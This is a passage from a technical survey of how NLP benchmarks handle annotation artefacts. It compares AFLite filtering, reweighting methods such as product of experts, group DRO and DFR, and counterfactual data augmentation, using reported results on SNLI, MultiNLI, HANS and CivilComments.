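AFLite keeps the examples that classifiers using RoBERTa's features get wrong, so RoBERTa should do badly on them whatever the reason for the errors. Its 30-point drop therefore does not show that 30 points of the original score came from artefacts. The fall in the hypothesis-only score, from 72.0% to 48.5%, is better evidence that the filter removed artefacts from SNLI. On QNLI, accuracy fell by 16 points with the whole input but by only 4.5 with the answer sentence alone, so the filter must mostly have removed something other than artefacts in the answer sentence.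 It may have removed another artefact, such as word overlap between question and answer, or just the easier questions.

Human performance on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. RoBERTa scored higher than people before filtering but 15 points lower afterwards, so the filtered benchmark shows a human advantage that the original did not show. But the ten-point fall in human performance suggests that some of the remaining pairs are ambiguous or mislabelled.

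### Sound examples lost and doubtful ones kept

Some of the pairs that AFLite removed from SNLI contain the cues that earlier studies had found. In one contradiction, the hypothesis has a woman "preparing to sleep on a treadmill", and sleeping was the activity that workers used most often to write contradictions. In another pair, the hypothesis has men watching tennis "because their brother is playing", and invented reasons like this usually signal a neutral label.

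Other removed pairs are valid examples. The premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" does entail the hypothesis "A man smiles". The pair supports the word-overlap shortcut, but a model also needs to learn that dropping details from a sentence usually preserves its truth. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove examples that are genuinely easy.

Some of the pairs that the filter kept have questionable labels. One has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium", the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" and the label neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. A wrong or debatable label is hard to predict from the features, so the filter is less likely to remove the example.

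Phang and colleagues found this tendency across whole datasets. In both SNLI and MultiNLI, annotators had agreed less often on the validation examples that AFLite kept than on the full validation set. Agreement fell further when stronger models supplied the features. They point out that disagreement may reflect real ambiguity rather than error. Even so, a benchmark that accepts only the majority label measures performance on such examples poorly.

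WinoGrande shows that a filter can discard a lot of useful training material. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people, but only after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark. Sakaguchi and colleagues report in a footnote that BERT and RoBERTa both scored at chance when trained only on the 9,248 training questions that the filter kept. RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on a similar number of questions (10,234) from the combined set of kept and removed questions.

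RoBERTa thus learned something from the removed questions that carried over to the questions AFLite had kept. This may have been commonsense reasoning or artefacts that the linear classifiers missed. Either way, training on the filtered questions alone failed. This is unsurprising, because AFLite looks for a set in which learning from some examples does not help to predict the others. If the features describe the task well, this objective also makes the task harder to learn. Training on filtered SNLI may have avoided this failure because the filtered set was far larger and the training version was less strictly filtered.

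### The choice of filtering model

AFLite can detect only artefacts that its features represent. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI using features from ESIM, an older neural model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data. It scored 71.4% when they used BERT's features and 62.6% when they used RoBERTa's own. Filtering with the stronger models' features also removed more data, but the comparison suggests that a filter built on today's models may leave cues that later models can exploit, as SWAG's filter did.

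There is some evidence that difficulty carries over between models. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that examples easy for a small language model are likely to be easy for larger ones too. The study used preference data, from which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, and classed between 64% and 81% of the examples as easy. With so many easy examples, the sets that different models find easy would overlap considerably by chance.

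A filtered test set can also be unfair to the model that supplied the features. Phang and colleagues studied this with 18 language models and four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They trained the linear classifiers only on training examples, then used them to remove easy examples from the validation sets.

Stronger filtering models generally produced harder test sets. With the strongest, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI examples, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this instability is expected, because when all the models score between about 35% and 45%, a few examples can change their order.

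The effect on the filtering model itself is too consistent to be chance. Almost every model dropped in the ranking when tested on data filtered with its own features, typically by several places, and none rose. In HellaSwag, however, BERT-large was the filter and had the highest score. The results are compatible because the other models tested on HellaSwag were weaker to begin with, so BERT-large could lose some of its lead and remain first. Phang and colleagues' comparison included several models of similar strength, so a smaller disadvantage would change the order.

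They suggest filtering with several different models at once, which should spread the disadvantage more evenly among them. This would take more computation, and it would not solve the problem of ambiguous examples, which every filter tended to keep.

### Later tests and more selective filters

AFLite has not been reliably useful on other language tasks. In *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied it to two datasets about the order of events in a text. They also selected test examples that go against common patterns in the training data, such as events mentioned out of chronological order. On TORQUE, AFLite left RoBERTa's overall F1 score almost unchanged (75.7 to 75.8) and lowered its average on these harder examples from 73.6 to 72.3.

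On MATRES, filtering without a particular artefact in mind lowered the overall micro-averaged F1 score, which counts every example equally, from 70.8 to 64.3. The score rose from 54.8 to 62.5 on examples that contradict the usual link between verb tense and event order, but fell from 59.2 to 50.3 on those that contradict the order of mention.

Developers of newer models also discard easy examples, but usually to make training more efficient. *R3* (2025), a method for training models that grade other models' answers, removes every example that a small language model grades correctly in all five runs, leaving 4,000 of about 14,000. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), which covers translation with prescribed terms, discards the 47.5% of examples in which an earlier model already used the right terms. Raising the share of hard examples in the terminology data improved the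 use of terms. These filters measure what a model can already do, whereas AFLite measures what classifiers can learn from the rest of the dataset. Neither measure shows whether an easy example contains an artefact.

More selective filters address this by using only information that should not be enough to determine the answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested one on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. They trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly without access to the questions.

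The Audit-Prune filter gives a high score to pairs whose true and false answers differ in the way that is typical of the dataset, for example because the true answer has more negations. It removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats. At the end, it restores any pairs it can without exceeding a chosen limit on how well the features predict the answer.

The researchers compared three ways of reducing the 790 pairs to 476. They measured the remaining cues by the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.715 after random removal, 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune. AFLite therefore removed much of the surface pattern, although it was not given specific cues to target. The test favours Audit-Prune because it uses the six features that Audit-Prune was designed to neutralise.

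Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether the cleaned data are better for training. They trained nine classifiers, built on the features of existing language models, to tell true answers from false ones, and tested the classifiers on 131 new questions whose false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full dataset, 24.2% with random subsets of 476 pairs and 45.0% with the 476 cleaned pairs. Five of the nine classifiers had statistically significant improvements. On 131 ordinary questions, none changed significantly. As with SNLI and HANS, filtering helped when the cue was misleading, though the Llama classifier still did worse than guessing.

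Even this filter may remove sound examples. TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, so true answers often have to deny one, and Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation can be appropriate for that reason.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts AFLite's repeated rounds of filtering to questions about images and videos. The filter scores each question with a model trained on the text of the other questions, without the images or videos. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark about space and distance in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", so a model can do well on them without using the video.

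The researchers judged the filter by how much a video model's score improved when it was given the videos. On the original benchmark, the difference was 12.4 points. After the filter removed 54% of the questions, it was 14.1 to 14.7 points, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 after random removal. Rules they wrote by hand for each type of question did better, with a difference of 16.7 points. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with few patterns of this kind, filtering worked no better than removing questions at random.

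## Reweighting examples

Reweighting avoids the main drawback of filtering, which is the loss of sound examples along with doubtful ones. Methods differ mainly in what the researcher must know beforehand. Some require a description of the artefact, others require knowing which examples contradict it, and a few require neither.

### The weighted loss

A weighted loss replaces the equal weights of standard training by multiplying each example's loss by its own number, $\alpha_i$:

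$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\ell\big(\hat{p}(y\mid x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the standard choice of weight, which is the probability of an input in the test data divided by its probability in the training data. The training probabilities then cancel, and the weighted training loss equals the ordinary test loss on average:

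$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]=\sum_{x,y}p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

This holds only if a given input has the same correct label in both datasets. That is a reasonable assumption for NLI artefacts, since changing how often people write "nobody" doesn't change whether a particular hypothesis follows from its premise.

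In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 pairs that contain a certain word are contradictions and 50 are entailments. If the two labels are equally common with this word in the test data, each contradiction gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and each entailment gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. A model that uses only the word can then do no better than give each of the two labels a probability of 50%, which raises its average loss from 0.20 to 0.69. It can still use the word to rule out the neutral label, because the training data contain no neutral pairs with that word to upweight.

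Large weights can also make training unstable, because a few examples dominate it. One remedy in Kimura and Hino's survey is to raise each weight to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, an entailment counts 4.4 times as much as a contradiction instead of 19 times. However, the weighted loss then no longer matches the test loss exactly.

### Known artefacts and bias models

Researchers rarely know the test distribution, but they may know the artefact. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) used that knowledge to build a bias model, a weak model that can learn little except the artefact. For HANS, this was a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

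The simplest way to use a bias model is to weight each example by one minus the probability $b$ that it gives the correct label:

$$\alpha_i = 1-b_{i,y_i}$$

Suppose the bias model gives a pair a probability of 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for each of the other labels. The pair's weight is 0.10 if its correct label is contradiction and 0.95 if it is entailment.

A product of experts uses the bias model inside the training loss instead. For each label, it multiplies the main model's probability by the bias model's and rescales the results to add up to one:

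$$\hat{p}_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p_i+\log b_i\big)$$

Training computes the loss on this combined prediction but updates only the main model, and only the main model is used at test time. The idea is that the bias model already accounts for whatever the artefact can predict, so the main model gains nothing by learning the artefact too.

The gradient shows how this works. Let $z_k$ be the main model's raw score for label *k*, before it turns scores into probabilities. The loss changes with that score at the rate

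$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=\hat{p}_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The push on the correct label's score therefore has size $1-\hat{p}_y$. If the main model starts out giving each label one third, the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. In standard training, the combined prediction is just the main model's own.

| Correct label | Standard training | Weight of 1 − *b* | Product of experts |
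|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, as the bias model predicts | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Entailment, against the bias model | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

At this point, both methods favour the counterexample by 9.5 to one, but they diverge as the main model learns. If the main model now gives the entailment pair 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each other label, the push under the weighted loss falls to 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. Under the product of experts, the bias model still lowers the combined probability of entailment to 0.49, so the push is 0.51. With the product of experts, the counterexample therefore continues to influence training strongly until the main model is confident enough to outweigh the bias model.

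The product of experts also removes the reward for learning the cue. If 100 pairs contain the cue and their labels match the proportions the bias model predicts, 90 are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral. The 90 contradictions raise the contradiction score by 0.10 each, or 9 in total. The other ten lower it by 0.90 each, which is also 9, so the changes cancel. In standard training, the same pairs raise the score by 60 and lower it by 3.3. With weights of 1 − *b*, they raise it by 6.0 and lower it by 3.2, so training still slightly encourages the main model to associate the cue with contradiction. Weights of 1/*b* would balance the labels exactly, but they would give each entailment or neutral pair 18 times the weight of a contradiction.

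In theory, the product trains the main model on exactly the right task if the artefact and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested the effect of this condition by adding a marker to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis. They trained a neural model similar to ESIM on three versions of the data, then tested it with random markers. The learned mixin in the table is a variant of the product of experts, and the last column shows a model that was also trained with random markers.

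| Marker in training | Standard | Weight of 1 − *b* | Product of experts | Learned mixin | Random markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label 80% of the time | 69.4% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Matches the label only 3% of the time | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Usually matches, but a second marker shows when it is random | 63.2% | 69.8% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 78.9% |

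Reweighting helped little in the second version because the marker only rules out one label. The bias model splits its probability between the other two, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, and these examples all get about the same weight. The product of experts does better because it uses the bias model's probabilities for all three labels. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples without the bias, and SNLI lacks such examples for the phrase "nobody is".

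In the third version, the independence condition did not hold, and the product of experts overcorrected. The second marker showed when the bias model was unreliable, so the main model learned to subtract the bias model's contribution in advance. When the main model was used alone, it gave the label indicated by a random marker an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the marker would give 33%. The learned mixin avoids this by multiplying $\log b_i$ by a factor that the main model computes for each input. The factor was almost zero when the first marker was random and averaged 1.9 otherwise.

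On HANS, where the artefact is real, both simpler methods raised BERT's accuracy, from 62.4% to 69.2% with weighting and to 67.9% with the product of experts. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.5% and 83.0% respectively. These figures are averages over eight runs. Single runs on HANS ranged from 62.5% to 74.5% with weighting and from 60.6% to 71.5% with the product of experts, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance.

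Weighting was less useful when Clark and colleagues tested it on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test in which each passage has an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. On one version of the test, the F1 score was 42.5% with standard training, 41.6% with weighting and 47.2% with the product of experts. A variant of the learned mixin reached 51.8%, but the researchers tuned one of its settings on the test set, so that figure is probably too high.

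Both approaches reduce the effective amount of training data, much as filtering does, and better tuning would not prevent this. The main model learns little from pairs that the bias model gets right, even though some of those pairs may be good examples of the task.

### Known groups

Other methods need no bias model but require a group label for every training example. A group is a combination of a class label and an attribute, such as entailments that contain a negation word. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where its accuracy is lowest.

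Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups, according to the three labels and the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the average loss of the worst group:

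$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(\hat{p}(y\mid x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. A group that the model handles badly therefore has more and more effect on training until another group becomes the worst.

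With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for standard training. Average accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.4%. Fixed weights that gave all six groups equal influence reached 64.8% worst-group accuracy, no better than standard training. The researchers suggest that these weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

Better fixed weights might not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of weights always matches the group DRO solution when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. In their counterexample, a model with one adjustable number is fitted to two examples. One setting gives a loss of at most 0.6 on both. But however the examples are weighted, the weighted average loss is lowest at a setting that fits one example well and has a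 loss of 1.0 on the other.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, changes much less of the model. A researcher trains the network in the standard way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on data with equally sized groups. This can work only if the frozen layers already compute the features the task needs, in a form that the last layer can use. Lovering and colleagues' evidence that BERT represents who did what to whom supports the first condition, but doesn't establish that the last layer can use this information.

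### Neither artefacts nor groups

Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no information about the artefact during training. It trains a model in the standard way, finds the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. If the first model relied on the word in the earlier example, it would get the 50 entailments wrong, and the second round would upweight them.

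The method relies on the first model's errors to identify counterexamples. The model also makes errors on mislabelled and unusually difficult examples, and upweighting these may do harm. If the first model has memorised the counterexamples, it makes no errors on them, so the second round will not upweight them.

### One comparison, two tasks

*UNMASK* compares these methods on HANS and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Many comments also have tags for the groups of people they mention. A model may learn to treat the mere mention of such a group as a sign of toxicity. The test combines eight of these tags, including Christian, Black and LGBTQ, with the two labels to make 16 groups.

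Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues they had already tested on each model to define the groups for DFR and to build the bias model for the product of experts. They tried DFR in its original form and in a version that fine-tunes the whole network on the balanced data. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
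|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 74.5% ± 1.4 | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 55.7% ± 0.7 |
| DFR, last layer only | No gain | No gain | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 72.1% ± 0.3 |
| DFR, fine-tuning | 56.8% ± 3.5 | 76.7% ± 0.7 | 67.0% ± 2.7 | 71.8% ± 1.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% ± 2.1 | 72.5% ± 0.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Product of experts | 63.8% ± 4.1 | 78.0% ± 1.1 | 66.0% ± 1.0 | 64.9% ± 1.6 |
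| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% ± 4.4 | 78.6% ± 0.6 | 64.7% ± 1.0 | 61.8% ± 0.3 |

The product of experts clearly improved BERT's accuracy on HANS, but the further gain from adding group weights is well within the variation between runs. Even with the best total accuracy of 65.0%, BERT still answered "entailment" for most non-entailed pairs, although its average accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed pair rose from 5% to 37%.

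Just Train Twice did almost as well as the plain product of experts on non-entailed pairs (31% against 33%). But its lower total accuracy implies that its accuracy on entailed pairs fell to about 85%, compared with 95% for the product of experts and 99% for standard training. (The paper's text gives both methods over 97% on these pairs, which doesn't fit its totals.) Just Train Twice therefore seems to have made BERT more likely to answer "non-entailment" whatever the pair, as well as better at telling entailed from non-entailed pairs.

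For this artefact, the choice of pretrained model made more difference than the choice of weights. With standard training alone, RoBERTa labelled about 50% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, more than BERT did with any method in the table. Because RoBERTa started so much higher, no method could add much. The product of experts raised its total by 3.5 points, and Just Train Twice lowered it by 2.0.

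BERT's accuracy on HANS after standard training also varies between papers. It was 62.4% in Clark and colleagues' experiments, ten points higher than in *UNMASK* and nearly as high as with *UNMASK*'s product of experts. The length of training may be one reason. *UNMASK* used five passes through MultiNLI in batches of 1,024, which is only about 1,900 updates, and Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising long after accuracy on MultiNLI has levelled off. Longer standard training might therefore have produced some of the gain that *UNMASK* got from the product of experts.

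Another of the paper's results suggests that much of the gain on HANS doesn't come from cancelling the overlap cue. When the bias model used only the ten individual words most closely linked to a label, it could not detect word overlap. The product of experts still raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS to 60.5%, and its accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 10% to 40%. This was a single training run on a test where scores vary a lot between runs. If the result holds up, much of the gain might come from shifting training towards difficult examples of any kind.

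On CivilComments, the order reversed. Retraining only the last layer, which had not helped on HANS, gave the best results for both models. The reversal is less clear if we compare the same version of DFR on both tasks. The version with fine-tuning leads the product of experts on CivilComments by 6.9 points for RoBERTa but by only 1.1 points for BERT, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

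Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the structure of the artefacts. In NLI, the cues are patterns of words linked to all three labels, and reweighting a frozen network's existing features may not be enough to correct them. In CivilComments, the cues all point to one label, and the frozen layers already separate toxic from non-toxic comments well, so a new last layer only has to change how much each feature counts.

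How the test measures success probably matters too. With standard training, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its main fault was missing toxic comments. A model that treats any mention of a group as toxic should instead fail on harmless comments that mention one. Most comments in the dataset are not toxic, so DFR's balanced data should make a model more likely to predict toxicity, which directly helps the worst group. A product of experts that cancels the link between identity and toxicity should make a model less likely to predict toxicity for these comments.

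The results for individual groups support this. Compared with bias models built from simpler cues, *UNMASK*'s bias model made the product of experts more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight groups and less accurate on toxic ones. Its average over the resulting 16 groups was 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.7% for standard training. The simpler word list, which contained only insults, gave a better worst-group score, 69.3% against 66.0%. A method can therefore reduce reliance on an artefact and still have a lower worst-group score.

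RoBERTa's advantage also disappeared on CivilComments, where it started 3.3 points below BERT. Better pretraining helped with word overlap but apparently not with the link between identity and toxicity.

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the methods to film reviews, correcting for the sentiment words that BERT had turned out not to depend on. Accuracy on IMDB was 92.1% with standard training, 91.9% with DFR and 92.0% with the product of experts. On short posts from Twitter, DFR lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 75.3%. The experiment used one training run, but its results fit the view that correcting for a cue helps only if the model misuses it.

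### Why weights can stop mattering

Reweighting makes errors on some training examples count more than errors on others. A large network can often fit every training example, which leaves no errors to weight. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

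The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Once a model classifies an example correctly, the loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where the margin *m* is the correct label's lead over its rival. Multiplying the loss by a weight is the same as shifting the margin by a constant:

$$\alpha\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln\alpha)}$$

A weight of 256 shifts the margin by only 5.5. As training continues, the parameters grow and scale up every margin, while the shift stays the same. Suppose example A has a weight of 1 and a margin of *s*, and example B has a weight of 256 and a margin of 1.1*s*, where *s* grows during training. B's weighted loss is 94 times A's when *s* is 10, but A's is 86 times B's when *s* is 100. Eventually, the examples with the smallest margins determine the boundary, whatever their weights.

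Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that linear models that can separate the training data converge to the same boundary under any bounded weights, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The weights affect only how fast a model gets there. When no linear boundary can separate the data, the model has to make some errors, and the weights affect the final solution.

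The result is weaker for neural networks. Xu and colleagues show that with a vanishingly small penalty on large parameters, the best solution has the same margin however the training examples are weighted. But two networks with the same margin can still classify new inputs differently. The proof also excludes networks with bias terms (constants added within each layer), such as BERT.

The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. In the linear case, the bound on the distance to the final direction shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bound at step 1,000 doesn't halve until step 1,000,000. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases and found that, with the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Fading is therefore unlikely to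 explain why BERT does badly after ordinary fine-tuning on reweighted examples, though it becomes a concern with long training or small datasets.

The product of experts should have the same weakness. A bias model that gives two labels probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 shifts the margin between them by ln 18, or about 2.9, and this shift also becomes negligible once the main model's scores are large enough.

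### Early stopping, regularisation and subsampling

Group DRO barely improved on standard training when Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI until it fitted almost all the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was 99.0% in training but only 66.4% in testing, compared with 65.7% in testing for standard training. Loss was close to zero in every group, so the algorithm had no worst group to improve. Stopping earlier, when the worst group's training accuracy was still 83.3%, raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 77.7%.

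Early stopping did not help standard training in the same experiment (66.0%). It helps a weighted loss because the weights still have an effect early in training. The best time to stop therefore depends on the training method. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data too.

Regularisation can also preserve the effect of example weights if it stops the parameters from growing. In a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men, a much stronger penalty on large parameters raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%. For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty made no difference or did harm. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, didn't preserve the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments,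 presumably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing.

An example with a weight of ten is supposed to stand for ten others. Byrd and Lipton point out that the weight loses this meaning if its effect depends on when training stops or on the strength of a penalty, and that there is no principled way to choose settings that would restore it.

Subsampling avoids the difficulty by discarding examples from the larger groups until they are all the same size. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing images of one class had a lasting effect on a network's predictions, and weighting the examples could not undo it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*: among the many solutions that fit all the training data, large networks tend to find one that requires memorising few examples.

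With the 1,000 pairs, for example, a model that relies on the word has to memorise the 50 entailments. Suppose the feature it has learned for the real task fails on 10% of pairs. Relying on that feature instead would mean memorising 100 pairs, so relying on the word takes less memorisation. Upweighting the entailments doesn't change either number. Subsampling to 50 pairs of each label does, because a model that relies on the word then has to memorise 50 pairs, and one that relies on the task feature only 10.

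The experiments fit this account, though they used images and simulated data rather than language. With upweighting, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the worst group of celebrity photographs, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had error rates above 60%. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of which agreed with the artefact, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5% and the largest models about 55%. When the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the artefact with noise, large models did best. With subsampling, a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

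DFR has both kinds of protection, because it trains on subsampled groups and retrains only the last layer, which has far too few parameters to memorise many examples. The frozen layers have already learned from the full dataset, so subsampling does less harm than it would if the whole network had to learn from the balanced data. Subsampling could be very harmful in NLI, since making the six MultiNLI groups the same size would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Any artefact not used to define the groups would also remain in those examples.

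## Adding examples

Adding examples can correct for a cue even when the dataset has no counterexamples to it, as with "nobody is" in SNLI. Researchers add perturbed copies that keep the original label, counterfactual copies edited so that a different label becomes correct, and entirely new examples. The effect on a cue depends on which sentence changes and whether the cue remains. The table shows this for the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example, whose hypotheses all contain a certain word.

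| Addition | Contradictions with the word | Entailments with the word | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| A copy of each pair with another word misspelled | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| Copies of 900 other entailments, with the word inserted harmlessly | 950 | 950 | 50% |
| A copy of each pair with a new premise that reverses the label | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Copies of 1,000 other entailments, with the word inserted to make them contradictions | 1,950 | 50 | 97.5% |
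| 1,000 new pairs from the same writers | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| 900 new entailments written to include the word | 950 | 950 | 50% |

Altered copies of training examples that keep the original label teach a model to ignore changes that don't affect the answer, while counterfactual examples teach it to change its answer when the correct label changes. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses the first method. It rewrites MultiNLI training examples in seven ways, aimed at cues such as word overlap, negation and length, and discards any rewrite that no longer fits its label.

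### Counterfactual edits by crowd workers

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs. Workers changed only the premise in one task and only the hypothesis in another. In each task, they wrote one version for each of the two labels that the original pair did not have, and they were told to avoid unnecessary changes. For example, "The man has no glasses" became "The man wears glasses", which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

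Three other workers checked each new pair. The researchers settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data. Each remaining original pair had four edited versions, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. The training set contained about 1,670 original pairs and 6,660 edited ones.

Rewriting the premise should weaken cues in the hypothesis most, because the same hypothesis then appears with all three labels. The words that workers added most often fit this. When they rewrote premises to turn contradictions into entailments, "sleeping" was among the most common additions, presumably because many hypotheses said that someone was asleep. But when they rewrote hypotheses to turn entailments into contradictions, one of the most common additions was "no", which added examples of the negation cue.

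The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on different mixtures.

| Training data | Original pairs | New premises | New hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

A model that ignored the premise would do badly on the new premises, because it would give an original pair and both edited versions the same label. If that label was right for the original, it would be wrong for both edited versions, and if it was wrong for the original, it would be right for exactly one of them. A model with accuracy *a* on the originals would therefore score (1 − *a*)/2 on the new premises. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the originals, so the formula gives 15.5% on the new premises,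 and the model scored 15.4%. For BERT trained on all of SNLI, the formula gives 4.8%, but BERT scored 54.3%. BERT therefore used the premise much of the time, as Srikanth and Rudinger later found for RoBERTa.

With the same number of training pairs, the edited data raised accuracy on new premises by 20 points and lowered it on original pairs by about four. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with this kind of edit, since the same process produced the training and test edits. On new hypotheses, the gain was only 3.5 points, and training on all of SNLI worked better.

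Kaushik and colleagues also edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and this time they tested on other sources. They compared BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with BERT trained on 1,700 reviews and their edited versions. The edited data raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. In a linear classifier, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped being strong predictors, because the workers who reversed the reviews' sentiment had left those words in place.

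### Ordinary examples as a rival

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing NLI test on another source in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, training on the original and edited pairs together gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

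On the negation stress test, adding thousands of edited pairs made the model less robust than either alternative, including leaving them out. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

They also found that the edited data were less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. This matters for the budget as well as for accuracy because, according to earlier work they cite, crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one.

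Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on correct edits can harm a model. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". The two hypotheses differ only in the verb, so training on the pair encourages a model to use the verb but not the number of children. The model may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

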